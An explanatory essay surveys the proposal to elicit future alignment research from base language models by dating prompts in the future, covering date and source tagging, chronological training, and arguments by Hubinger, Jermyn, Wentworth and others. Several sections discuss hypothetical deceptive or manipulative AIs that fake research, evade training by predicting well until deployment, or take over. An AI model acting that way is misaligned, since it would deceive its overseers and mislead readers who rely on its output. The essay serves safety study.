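# Eliciting future alignment research from language models by giving prompts a later publication date

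## The proposal and where it came from

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a piece of text will continue. Since 2021, some people who work on AI safety have discussed using that ability to obtain research that nobody has written yet. They mostly want research on AI alignment, which is roughly the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people want. The user gives the model the opening of a paper, forum post or textbook dated years in the future, and the model writes the rest. If the method worked, the field could now read research that would otherwise take decades to produce.

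The clearest example of the idea is a reader's comment on a published conversation between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The conversation began on a chat server on 5 September 2021. Ngo thought it likely that AI systems would become far better than people at understanding the world, and at limited jobs such as alignment research, before they became far better at seeking power. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. The commenter imagined somebody typing "Advanced AI Alignment, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, release date: March 2067, Chapter 1:" into GPT-6, then a placeholder name for some much stronger successor to GPT-3. The model should then return its best estimate of what that book will contain.

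The commenter granted that some prompts would be dangerous, such as one that introduces the output of a superintelligence bent on human happiness. But the commenter thought the textbook would be enormously valuable and would probably contain no knowledge that could directly wreck the world, and that the model would do nothing beyond writing what it expected a future Yudkowsky to write.

The case for the proposal depends on how hard alignment is. The online reference Arbital, in its entry *AI alignment*, describes the problem as getting good outcomes by building an agent that brings them about. Developers train such a system on examples instead of writing out its aims line by line, and a system that behaves well on the examples may behave differently in situations they did not cover. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, most current language models are pretty well aligned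 and the serious worry concerns later ones. People who share that worry would like the answers before the later systems arrive, and one way to get them would be a model that can write an alignment textbook without being a dangerous agent itself.

### What a predictor does with a prompt

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. Developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run the model over it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After many of these corrections the developers have a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Given an exam question, a base model may continue with the answer or with more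 exam questions, since both follow exam questions in real documents.

For a base model, the user's prompt acts as a condition. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, P(text | prompt), on the assumption that the document opens with the prompt. The probability of a whole chapter is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. To sample a chapter, the program repeatedly picks a token at random in proportion to its probability and adds it to the text, so two runs on the same title page give different chapters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 95% to the kind of continuation a joker in 2021 would have written and 5% to the kind a real textbook in 2067 would contain. About 19 in 20 sampled chapters would then be jokes, even if the user wanted the textbook.

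Arun Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, argued that a generative model produces what is likely to follow a prompt, not what would best satisfy it. A prompt that asks for a large number of paperclips yields somebody buying them at a shop, because that is how people usually get them, rather than a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Likewise, a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike yields the broadcast most typical of a world facing one. A very good model would even account for when communications fail.

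The proposal treats the language model as a predictor, meaning that its outputs are its best estimate of what text would appear, given what it has been shown. Pretraining makes that description plausible but doesn't guarantee it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list other things a trained model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that tries to minimise its prediction error, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They adopt the predictor as their working hypothesis because knowing only that a model was trained on prediction gives no grounds for trusting it on inputs unlike its training data, and a prompt dated 2067 is very unlike that data.

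*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a language model to a predictor of camera footage. The camera is the whole process that turns events into training data: somebody writes something, a website publishes it, a program collects it and a filter lets it through. To predict the resulting text well, a model needs some picture of the world that produced it. When conditioned on a prompt, the model estimates which states of the world would be most likely to have produced that prompt, and from those states it estimates what text comes next. If a prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then opens a document from one year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher did in the meantime. The model can also infer earlier events from later ones. For example, a report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure was there yesterday.

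The user can condition the model only on observations, never directly on facts. A title page can establish that a document calls itself an alignment textbook, but not that the methods in it work. The model predicts what would follow such a title page, so if the most likely author is a crank, it will produce the textbook a crank would write.

### From a comment thread to a paper

The replies to the 2021 comment already contained much of what later writers worked on. One respondent had tried the idea on the small open model GPT-J and got an index with some chapter names, but thought it quite unclear what GPT-6 would return. It might be the rest of the comment, an article about the book, a spoof, or a fake by an AI that the model predicted would have taken over by 2067. More fundamentally, the respondent worried that the model would have to represent Yudkowsky in great detail to write what he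 would write in the future, and that training might find a simpler, goal-directed way of predicting text long before it found such a representation. Another respondent accepted that safe prompts existed but worried about unsafe ones, because once one laboratory had such a model, governments would probably have their own within a year or so, and nobody could control what those users typed in.

Some of the commenter's answers were technical. Developers could add metadata tags giving every training document's true source and date, so that a prompt could ask for a published book rather than a blog post. A small team could run the model in a closed room without internet, sample many versions of the textbook, and check them all, on the theory that checking a solution is easier than finding one. These measures would help a fair amount against spoofs but do little about the worry over what kind of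 model training would produce.

Several people turned the idea into something like a research programme in 2022. Jose credits the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who describes language models as simulators. By July, Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) had set out the most ambitious version. Jermyn started from a smaller problem, in which a model writes the answers of "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher". The model may continue the text as a capable and honest Alice, an overconfident one, or a deceptive AI that plays along until it can seize control. Adding evidence to the prompt changes how likely each of these is. For example, including 132 theorems that Alice has proved makes the overconfident Alice less likely.

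Jermyn then applied the same technique to a whole fictional history, in which humanity agrees in the year 2000 to ban research into more capable machine learning, treat chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spend 2% of its income on alignment. The arrangement holds for two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers publish a textbook, with proofs, on how to align a superhuman AI, and over the following century others check it by machine and by hand. The prompt ends where the contents of the textbook begin.

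The date matters less here than it did in the 2067 prompt. The textbook is good because of the altered past, in which people had time and nobody built a dangerous AI. Jermyn acknowledged that the scheme needs a model that stays accurate however strange the condition. In a follow-up of 21 July 2022, Jermyn dropped that assumption and considered models that cannot handle invented pasts. For these, Jermyn made the much more modest proposal of asking for a copy of the Alignment Forum, the website where many alignment researchers publish, as it will stand five years ahead. Jermyn chose a short interval because a world fifty years on has a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI whose writings could pass for human research.

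Johannes Treutlein's post of 18 July 2022 was about what the model should be trained to do. A prediction can make itself true, as when a forecast of a market crash causes people to sell. Jose's post of the same day summarises the remedy Treutlein discussed, which was to score the model only on text that already exists, so that it gains nothing by influencing events. Treutlein also noted that a date given only in the prompt cannot distinguish a text written in 2030 from one written today by someone pretending to be in 2030. Distinguishing them would require a separate channel that gives the model observations it treats as true. Treutlein did not pursue this option because he had a more modest use in mind, in which researchers would have a model draft and criticise alignment posts, then train it further on the improved results. Jose also allowed for this kind of use, with a model too weak to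 replace a researcher but good enough to expand an outline or find faults in a draft.

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, posted on 1 September 2022, James Lucassen tried to quantify how improbable a world one can safely ask a model for. Lucassen imagined a prompt made of invented documents, such as press statements and news stories about a sudden worldwide effort on alignment, followed by the title "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". The danger is that the model treats a hidden, manipulative AI as the best explanation for such good fortune and then writes what that AI would write.

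Lucassen assumed that a manipulative AI could make any condition come true. If the condition has probability x in a world without such an AI, then by Bayes' rule, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 100 that there is one, and the prompt describes something that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening by itself. The odds are now even, and half of all the overviews come from the manipulator. Lucassen concluded that nobody should condition on an event whose probability is below a floor, which is the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of success by some other route. If the other route has odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), the floor in this example is one in 400. At that probability, four in five overviews come from the manipulator, so the simulation is no better than the other route. The rule is only as good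 as the guess at the prior odds, but it does show that imagining a better world carries more risk, which the 2021 comment had not taken into account.

The 2023 paper, dated 19 January, brought these ideas together. In it, Evan Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton described careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models. They advised asking a model for the most useful things humans could write, and not asking it to predict itself or any other AI, since the predicted AI might not be safe. Alignment research is their running example. One way to ask for it is to condition on "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050". The model would then have to infer a plausible course of events up to that year and predict what researchers would most likely have posted by then.

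Hubinger and colleagues were "relatively agnostic" about whether to prompt for a document from the future or one from an altered present. The second kind of document exists today, in a world that differs from ours in whatever way would make the document good. A prompt set in the future may return the work of powerful AIs with bad intentions. The altered present avoids much of that risk but limits ability, because a model that predicts only what could plausibly happen now will never show a skill that nobody now has. And if the prompt insists that a full solution to alignment appeared this week, the model may predict a world where something very odd has happened, perhaps one where an AI has fooled everyone, which is Lucassen's problem again. Hubinger and colleagues also suspected that models of the time did not predict the future at all when given a future date, and they removed one example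 of a future-dated prompt from the paper after further tests left the effect in doubt.

These writers did not work independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is sound. Hubinger mentored Treutlein, Jose and Lucassen. Jermyn wrote the first of the 2022 posts in reply to a question from Hubinger. The group's objections to their own scheme are more credible, however, because they wanted it to work.

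### The two claims in dispute

The proposal rests on two claims. The first is that a predictive model can produce the work of excellent researchers without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal in the world. The second is that it can estimate what those researchers will write without working through the problems they will have solved.

The two claims are somewhat harder to reconcile than the 2067 prompt makes it seem. If the second claim is false, a model that writes a correct textbook has done the research somewhere along the way, and its safety depends on whether anything can do that kind of research without pursuing goals. If the second claim is true, the danger is smaller, but it is harder to see where the textbook's new results would come from.

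## The theoretical case for dating a prompt in the future

The main reason to give a prompt a future date is that much research has to be done in sequence. Researchers in 2050 will have had more than two decades to try ideas, watch them fail and build on the ones that held up. Researchers can't fix a method until someone has shown where it fails, and hiring more people today does little to speed this up.

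John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave two more reasons in a 2022 essay that is mostly about the idea's limits. First, the predicted researchers should do about as well as the real ones would have, and possibly better, since the model can run faster than real time. Second, it is simple to train a model to imitate people, and the model's aims would be about as good as theirs.

The plan to sample many textbooks and check them all assumes that alignment proposals are much easier to check than to produce, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring their product. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this. Nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people would want from a powerful AI, and checking a proposal written to mislead exposes the reader to being misled.

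### From the prompt to the document

Suppose the prompt gives the title, author and date of an Alignment Forum post from 2035. Many states of the world could account for such a post, and a predictor's output is an average over them:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(world | prompt) × P(text | world, prompt)

No real model could consider every possible world separately. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and remote events only roughly, because details about remote events do little to improve its prediction of the next token.

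What a model infers about the world from a prompt depends on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a report that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one whose training data included his childhood there might infer an earthquake. The user sees only the output, so somebody who types "2035" cannot tell directly whether it reflects nine years of ordinary progress or something much stranger.

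Dates raise a special difficulty because language models are usually trained on documents in shuffled order. A model that predicts the next frame from a camera is always predicting something later than what it has seen. For a language model, the date of writing is one more hidden fact to estimate from clues such as vocabulary, the events a document mentions and any date printed on it. This kind of training does not require the model to treat years after its cutoff as possible answers.

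### Why a typed date is weak evidence

Treutlein objected to typed dates because a text written today can carry any date. Every future-dated document in a model's training data, whether a novel or a forum joke, was written by someone who did not know the future, so the model has good reason to expect that the next one was too.

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to hope that dating a prompt in the future might work. Training text comes from many different years, and developers often train a model on text up to, say, 2021 and then train it further on text from 2022. A model could learn from this that its collection of text keeps growing. That depends on whether it takes its "camera", the process that collects the text, to be still running or to have stopped on a known date.

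To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model assigns a 1-in-10,000 chance that a document of this kind really comes from 2035, and estimates that 1 in 1,000 of the documents written before its cutoff are falsely dated 2035. The odds that a document dated 2035 is genuine are then about 1 to 10, or 9%. Hubinger and colleagues' paper describes two ways to improve these odds. Accurate tags on the training text make false dates rarer, and training in date order makes genuine later documents more probable.

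The user can also add evidence to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the textbook online on several days, none of them 1 April, along with technical reviews, press coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements, all of which a hoaxer would find hard to supply. But an elaborate prompt may resemble the many examples of prompts in the training data, and the model may then write what a user would type next. A capable model might also detect an invalid signature, so they suggest leaving out whatever nobody can forge today and letting the model fill the gap with its own estimate.

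There is some evidence that stating a year in the prompt changes only some of a model's behavior. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year a model takes to be the present in two ways. They asked for it directly, and they checked whether the model continued openings such as "In 2030 there" with a past-tense verb or with a present- or future-tense one. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. These tests concern the present year, not the date of a document, so they are only loosely relevant to the proposal. Still, a model that gives the year as 2040 when asked, but uses verb tenses as if it were the 2020s, is poorly suited to writing as somebody in 2040 would.

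### True tags for date and source

If all the training text carries accurate metadata tags, a prompt can set the date in the tag rather than in the document. The model has much more reason to trust a date in the tag, because people who write fiction set in the future do not write the tags. Hubinger and colleagues credit Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds with the idea of inserting the tag at a random point in each document. The model then learns to write text that fits a date when the tag comes early, and to estimate a date from text when the tag comes late. The user could open a tag at the end of a finished sample and read off the probability the model gives to each year. If the model strongly favoured 2024 for a post that claimed to be from 2035, the post would be an imitation.

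The scheme depends on developers using only genuine tags in training. Hubinger and colleagues want them to commit to this and to make the commitment as obvious to the model as possible. The prompt will carry a false tag, since no post from 2035 exists yet, but the researchers think this is acceptable as long as no false tag enters training. The model should learn to predict the data developers collect rather than what users type. This could fail if the model instead learns to predict any text that resembles its training data.

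In the invented example, tags that wrongly showed 2035 on one document in a million would turn odds of 1 to 10 into odds of 100 to 1. At one error in 10,000, the odds would be even. Real date tags are imperfect. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes models built to know nothing after a given date, reports errors in recorded publication dates despite careful curation. The timestamps in *TiMoE* (2025), a system that combines small models trained on different periods, show when a document was collected, not when it was written.

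Developers can limit the harm from errors of this kind by deleting any training document whose date tag falls after the cutoff. The larger difficulty is that the model then never sees such a tag, so it has to infer what "2035" means from how text changed between earlier years. Tagging documents by collection date obscures that change, because a page written in 2009 may be tagged 2024.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested date tags on a small scale. They further trained T5, a Google language model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with names and dates blanked out for the model to fill in. One version was trained with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence, and another on the same sentences without it. They tested both on news from 2019 and 2020, scoring overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100. The tagged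 model scored 29.5 and the untagged one 27.8. On a separate set of questions about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for, the scores were 22.2 and 19.8.

So a tag for a year outside that training helped a little, but the gain may not come from forecasting. An untagged model tends to average over all its training data about a player's clubs, whereas a tagged one can learn that 2019 probably resembles 2018. A separate model trained only on the 2018 news scored 21.8 on the changing facts, nearly as much as the tagged model, which suggests that most of the gain there came from preferring recent information. The original T5 was also trained on web pages collected in April 2019, so it may already have seen some of the 2019 facts. Filling in a footballer's club a year later is also very different from writing research that will take ten years.

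Tagging documents by source has worked better. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test results of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Adding an address to the prompt could also steer the trained model. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, raised its score.

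The invented address "factquizmaster" is relevant to the proposal because a tag for 2035 would also be a value the model had never seen. But the address is made of familiar words that describe what the site would contain, while "2035" gets its meaning from coming after 2034, so the model would have to supply the content itself.

Tags can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with artificial languages in which models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at inferring hidden context from short prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. A title page is a short prompt, and although the tag would supply the date and the website, the model would still have to infer how competent the author is. If the finding carries over to ordinary text, the user would need to provide much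 more than a title.

### Training in date order

The other remedy is to train the model on documents in the order people wrote them. At every point in training, the model has seen only older documents and has to predict newer ones, so a question about next month has the same form as its training task. The model would then give later documents a much higher probability. In the invented example, if this raised the chance of a genuine 2035 document from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even a typed date would give odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a genuine document.

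Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the text arrives in a steady flow, each document is only slightly newer than the ones before it, so the model mostly practices very short forecasts. Developers could leave gaps in the data to train longer forecasts, but this yields few examples, since twenty-five years of text contain 300 separate one-month steps and only two separate ten-year steps. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers could probably build up from reliable short forecasts to longer ones, but saw less reason to expect a model to make the jump unaided.

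A model can at least be trained on text in chronological order. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained first on text up to December 1999 and then on each later year in turn, with a copy saved for every year to 2024. They were meant to test whether news predicts stock returns, where knowledge of later events would spoil the result.

The usual worry about such training is that a model forgets old material as it learns new material. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six open models on web text from after their cutoffs and found little net loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.043 on average for questions about news from after the cutoff and by 0.027 for questions about earlier news. But only 30–40% of the web addresses in each new collection were new. The rest were pages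 that the crawler had visited before, so the models trained on old material again alongside the new, and Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting mainly to this. Training in strict date order would remove most of that benefit.

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on the same dated biographies, either in date order or shuffled. The biographies described 25,000 invented people at many dates between 2000 and 2024. Each began with the year, and details such as employer changed over time. Models trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year. Models trained in date order did well on whatever they had read most recently and badly on the rest, and they made almost no use of the year at the start of each biography.

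Zhao and Zhu explain this by asking how much a model gains from looking at the year. Over any stretch of training, the gain is the lowest loss it can reach without the year minus the lowest loss it can reach with it. They show that this difference equals a quantity called conditional mutual information:

gain = MI(value; year | person and attribute)

This measures how much knowing the year helps predict a fact, such as a person's employer, once you know who the person is. When records are in date order, neighbouring records come from neighbouring years, when the person usually has the same job. The gain is therefore close to zero, and training does not push the model to attend to the year. When records are shuffled, the same person appears with several employers in quick succession, and only the year distinguishes them.

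If this holds for larger models and real text, the two remedies work against each other. A model learns what a date tag means by seeing many dates mixed together, and training in date order removes that mixture. Models trained in date order did need 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu also designed an arrangement of the data that preserves old knowledge while letting the model learn updates quickly, but quick updating is a different goal from predicting years after the training data ends. Their largest model had 682 million parameters and the biographies followed a few dozen templates, so the conflict is a reason for caution but doesn't show that combining the remedies fails.

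A model trained on data in date order might also learn a rough timeline without date tags. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on one dataset after another encoded when they had learned information, and that this encoding persisted through further training on shuffled data. The experiments involved only fine-tuning of fairly small models, and it remains open whether the same encoding forms when a model is trained from scratch.

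### Asking for a highly cited paper

A document's date gives the model little information about the document's quality. One participant in the online discussions proposed tagging every scientific paper with its publication date and number of citations, then asking the model for a paper with a future date and a high citation count. The participant argued that the model need only predict that the journal *Nature* will not have become a crank publication in twenty years, and it would then seriously try to write what *Nature* would print.

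Citations are better evidence of a paper's quality than a title that promises a full solution, because they come from other researchers. But they measure influence rather than quality, and researchers often cite a paper to disagree with it. Citations also take time to build up, so a tag that combines the year 2035 with thousands of citations implies that somebody collected the paper well after 2035. The model then has to condition on a later world than the date alone suggests.

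Asking for quality also changes who the author is likely to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correctly tagged alignment post from 2035 has a 50% chance of coming from people who have made real progress, a 30% chance of coming from people who have made little, and a 20% chance of coming from an AI. The user then adds "highly cited" to the prompt. Suppose 60% of the posts from the first group become highly cited, 10% from the second, and 90% from AIs. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching rate and dividing by the total, 0.51, gives new chances of about 59%, 6% and 35%.

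| Author of the 2035 post | Before | Rate of "highly cited" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with real progress | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 59% |
| People with little progress | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% |
| An AI | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 35% |

The condition nearly eliminates the weak posts, as the user wanted. It raises the share of good human work by nine percentage points and the share written by an AI by fifteen. If the user then adds another sign of quality with the same three rates, independent of the citations, the chances become 52%, 1% and 47%. Hardly any weak posts remain at that point, so adding more signs of quality does little except replace human authors with AIs.

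The rates would also change over time. Hubinger and colleagues compare asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, when the players would have been human, with asking for one in 2022, when they would almost certainly have been machines. As AI systems get better at research, an excellent paper becomes more likely to be the work of an AI.

An AI author need not be hostile, but a hostile one that expected people to consult predictive models could publish work meant to manipulate whoever read the prediction. To predict such work, a model would only have to understand that such an AI could exist and make its best guess at what it would write. The model would not have to be as clever as that AI or to have seen one in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues note that predicting 2035 is fairly safe if dangerous AIs are unlikely to exist then and unsafe if they are likely to, which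 means the method fails in the futures where people need it most.

### How much research a prompt could return

Hubinger and colleagues advise asking only for human work, which implies an upper limit on what a prompt can elicit. They put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Beyond it, an AI is the most likely author of the text, however carefully the user words the prompt. The limit is far below what the 2067 textbook was meant to provide. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will fall below it, and that research obtained from those models would help to align their successors.

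They also advise against asking for more than a model can deliver, whatever the cause of that limit. A more demanding condition makes an AI author more likely, even if it doesn't improve the output. They suggest working through a series of increasingly unlikely conditions and stopping when the results stop improving.

Repeating the request is a poor way to get around the limit. Suppose a user asks for the next five years of research, puts it into a new prompt as if it existed today, and asks for five more. The new prompt then contains five years of research that appeared overnight, which is far less probable than the same research done over five years, and the most likely explanation for it is a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend many separate, fairly ordinary prompts on different parts of the problem.

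If each sample independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive AI, the user should expect to get one after about 1/p samples. That is a hundred samples at 1%, and about three at the 35% in the table if every AI author were deceptive. But if only the user is uncertain whether deceptive AIs will exist, and the model's predictions already settle the question, then the samples are all safe or all unsafe, and taking more of them doesn't increase the risk.

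Separate prompts lose much of the benefit of a future date, which is that the research could be done in sequence. Jermyn, who more cautiously proposed asking for five years of the Alignment Forum, recognised this. Parallel requests should work well if alignment divides into many parts, but if it needs one long chain of discoveries, the user has to ask for a longer interval and find some way of making dangerous AI less likely during it. Jermyn's mild example was a prompt in which the United States bans the export of AI chip designs, which would set chip production back by a few years. He also suggested asking what researchers five years from now wish they had worked on instead. The answer could save years of research even if it contained no new results.

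### Wentworth's argument about distance

In a 2022 essay, Wentworth questions whether any date is far enough away to be useful and near enough to be safe. He imagined asking a model for one of his own posts from 2050. If the model is poor at extrapolating, it returns something like what he already writes, and the prompt gains nothing. If it extrapolates very well, and the world is in fact heading for an AI takeover, it predicts that the takeover happens before 2050. It then writes what the victorious AI would publish under Wentworth's name, which would presumably be an attempt to influence the reader. The model therefore has to extrapolate far enough to produce new research, but not so far that it imitates that AI. Nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. Wentworth thought a prompt for the near future was much safer than one for 2050.

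Wentworth measured the difficulty in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible futures. Suppose the model estimates that humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI on its present course. Narrowing the set to the futures in which humanity survives takes 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32. If the chance were one in a million, it would take about 20. He claims that predicting human researchers can supply only a limited number of bits, so it mainly helps when humanity is already fairly close to success.

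Rare futures tend to be strange. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is one in a million, most futures without a takeover probably avoided it because of something like a nuclear war, an asteroid or the arrival of aliens. Hardly any contain researchers working quietly for decades. Specifying only that "no AI takes over" would therefore mostly select disasters, so the user would have to describe the desired world in detail.

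Prompts condition on observations, which makes matters worse because a convincing imitation matches the prompt as well as a real post does. At a 1-in-32 chance of survival, there are 31 futures with a takeover for every one without. Suppose every surviving future contains the post the user asked for. If the AI publishes a convincing imitation in more than about one in 31 of the takeover futures, most of the matching posts are imitations. Evidence in the prompt that the future went well helps only to the extent that an AI would not or could not fake it.

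Wentworth would have preferred to simulate researchers in a stable world with no dangerous AI, but he argued that prompting cannot achieve this because a prompt only selects among the texts that the model predicts for our own world. Simulating a different world would require changing the model's internals, which researchers had begun to do for simple facts.

A commenter disagreed, pointing out that models read plenty of fiction set in other worlds, and suggested asking for a post by somebody who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth replied that people in this world wrote all that fiction, so the model would return what a present-day author imagines such a researcher writing, and present-day authors don't know what such a researcher would actually write. The commenter thought that enough prompting could get the model to treat the request as fact. Wentworth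 accepted this for dates, because forum posts cover a fairly wide range of years and a model could plausibly learn how they change and extrapolate to 2050. He did not accept it for safer worlds, because all the training data comes from our world.

That concession favours a future date over an altered history, because the training data covers many dates but only one world. But his refusal may be too strong. A model can be unsure how this world will turn out without seeing examples from others, and conditioning can use that uncertainty by giving more weight to the futures that go well. This fails if the model is nearly certain that things will go badly. The disagreement is therefore about how confident a very good predictor would be, which nobody can settle by looking at how prompts work.

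Another commenter objected to counting improbability as difficulty. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days over several months is extremely improbable but not strange. A user could specify weather that happened to affect turnout in a few important elections, bringing in politicians who regulated AI very strictly. This condition would take many bits to specify but require little of the model. The commenter admitted that the model might suspect an AI of controlling the weather. The condition helps only if it makes a dangerous AI less likely faster than it makes the whole story suspicious, which is the same trade-off as in the citation example.

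A third suggestion was to keep the date from advancing. The model would predict a researcher who repeatedly relives roughly the same day, with no memory of earlier rounds but with a written record of the work done in them. This would allow long chains of research without entering the years in which an AI takeover is likely. However, the prompt would have to explain where the written record came from, and Hubinger and colleagues' objection to importing future research also applies to it.

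Despite all this, Wentworth considered predicting human researchers the best of the simple alignment ideas he had examined. He wrote that if a model with human-level general intelligence arrived next month and nobody could delay its release, the user should ask it for future alignment research. The user should start with a date in the near future and read the results before going further, because they might contain warnings or a better plan. He did not expect this to work, and thought people would mostly improve their chances by getting closer to a solution themselves.

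## Whether predicting researchers avoids building an agent

Wentworth's objections were about which future a prompt selects, and they would apply even to a perfect predictor. A separate dispute is whether the predictor itself would be an agent, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effect on the world in pursuit of a goal. Supporters of the proposal hope to get research ability without building one.

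Proponents argue that pretraining rewards a model only for accurate prediction, so the model writes each word because it is likely, regardless of its effect on readers. A predicted paper may show a lot of planning, but the planning serves the aims of the researcher whose writing the model predicts. On this view, the user gets a researcher's work from a system with no aims of its own. Critics have questioned every step. Agency could enter through the predictor, the predicted author, or the people and programs that act on the text, and preventing it in one of these may not prevent it in the others.

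### The predictor and the predicted author

In 2022 Janus, the pseudonymous writer whom Jose credited with the strategy, published *Simulators*, an essay that distinguishes a predictor from the people it predicts. Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of a person with a goal but are not themselves an agent. In the same way, a base model can continue a text about a kind character or a murderous one without sharing either character's aims. Janus argued that this differs from the AIs early writers on AI risk had imagined, which were agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Scott Alexander explained the essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

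Alexander repeats Janus's story of a user who got a stupid answer from a model, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a much better answer. Both times the model was only continuing a text, but the second text had a cleverer character in it. A future-dated prompt relies on the same effect when it describes an author instead of giving an instruction.

Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, set out two hypotheses behind this picture. The first is that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it. The second, taken from Janus, is that such a model can simulate agents with any goal, pursued with any degree of skill. In their example, the model surrounds a story's hero with enemies because stories have enemies, even though this is bad for the hero. So a model that predicts an alignment researcher is no more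 committed to the researcher's aims than to anyone else's.

The argument also depends on the model ignoring the later effects of what it writes. Alexander recalls an old worry that a question-answering machine might reduce the universe to uniform goo, so that "a uniform goo" would be the right answer to every question. Hubinger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model makes each output the best prediction available and never worsens an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, though it might describe an agent that did.

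Alexander thought language models already worked this way. A person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone the library in Oxford and ask. A language model might be able to explain how to make that call, but it just predicts the text, and Alexander did not expect better models to behave differently. However, a base model can't make phone calls, so the fact that it doesn't call the library is weak evidence about whether it has goals.

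### Whether training produces such a predictor

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing events, because the text already exists and the model's guess about one word cannot change the next word it has to predict. But an agent that predicted accurately in order to survive training, and planned to do something else afterwards, could get the same score as an honest predictor.

The respondent in the 2021 thread feared that training would produce a goal-directed system before it produced a detailed representation of Yudkowsky. They thought that training the model on people's ratings of its answers would be even worse, because that amounts to searching for whatever strategies raise the ratings.

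Hubinger and colleagues' paper gives a partial answer. It compares possible systems by how much information it takes to specify each one, given a good picture of the world. Any system that predicts text well needs that picture, so an honest predictor and a deceptive agent both have to represent Yudkowsky, but their goals differ. The goal "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of information to specify, so training may more easily find an agent that has some simple goal and works out what its trainers want to see. "Predict the next token" is about as simple as a goal can be, so the deceptive agent loses most of that advantage over an honest predictor.

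Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor also needs a rule for what counts as the data it is predicting in situations that training never settled, such as a world with nobody left to collect text. A deceptive agent doesn't need such a rule, because it can adopt whichever one serves its goals, but it does need a way to measure progress toward those goals, such as a count of the world's paperclips. The comparison depends on which is simpler, the rule or the measure. They don't measure the simplicity of either, though they suggest that developers could help by collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible.

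A deceptive agent must also understand its own situation and care about what happens later. Pretraining gives little reward for that understanding and no direct reward for caring about the future, which is some reason to expect an honest predictor. But understanding where it fits into the world does eventually help a model predict, for instance when it reads papers about systems like itself. And people plan years ahead, so a model that predicts people well must be able to represent long-term planning. Further training might turn that ability into planning on the model's own behalf. Hubinger and colleagues think this is especially likely under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions.

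Future-dated prompts would also make a deceptive system harder to catch, because nobody can compare a predicted 2067 textbook with the real one. Researchers could check whether the predicted world changes in believable ways, but Hubinger and colleagues put little trust in containing a deceptive model once it exists. They hope pretraining won't produce one, and they want to confirm this with tools that examine a model's internal workings. They claim only that prediction poses the easiest version of this problem among approaches that might be both safe and competitive.

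### Managing time and attention

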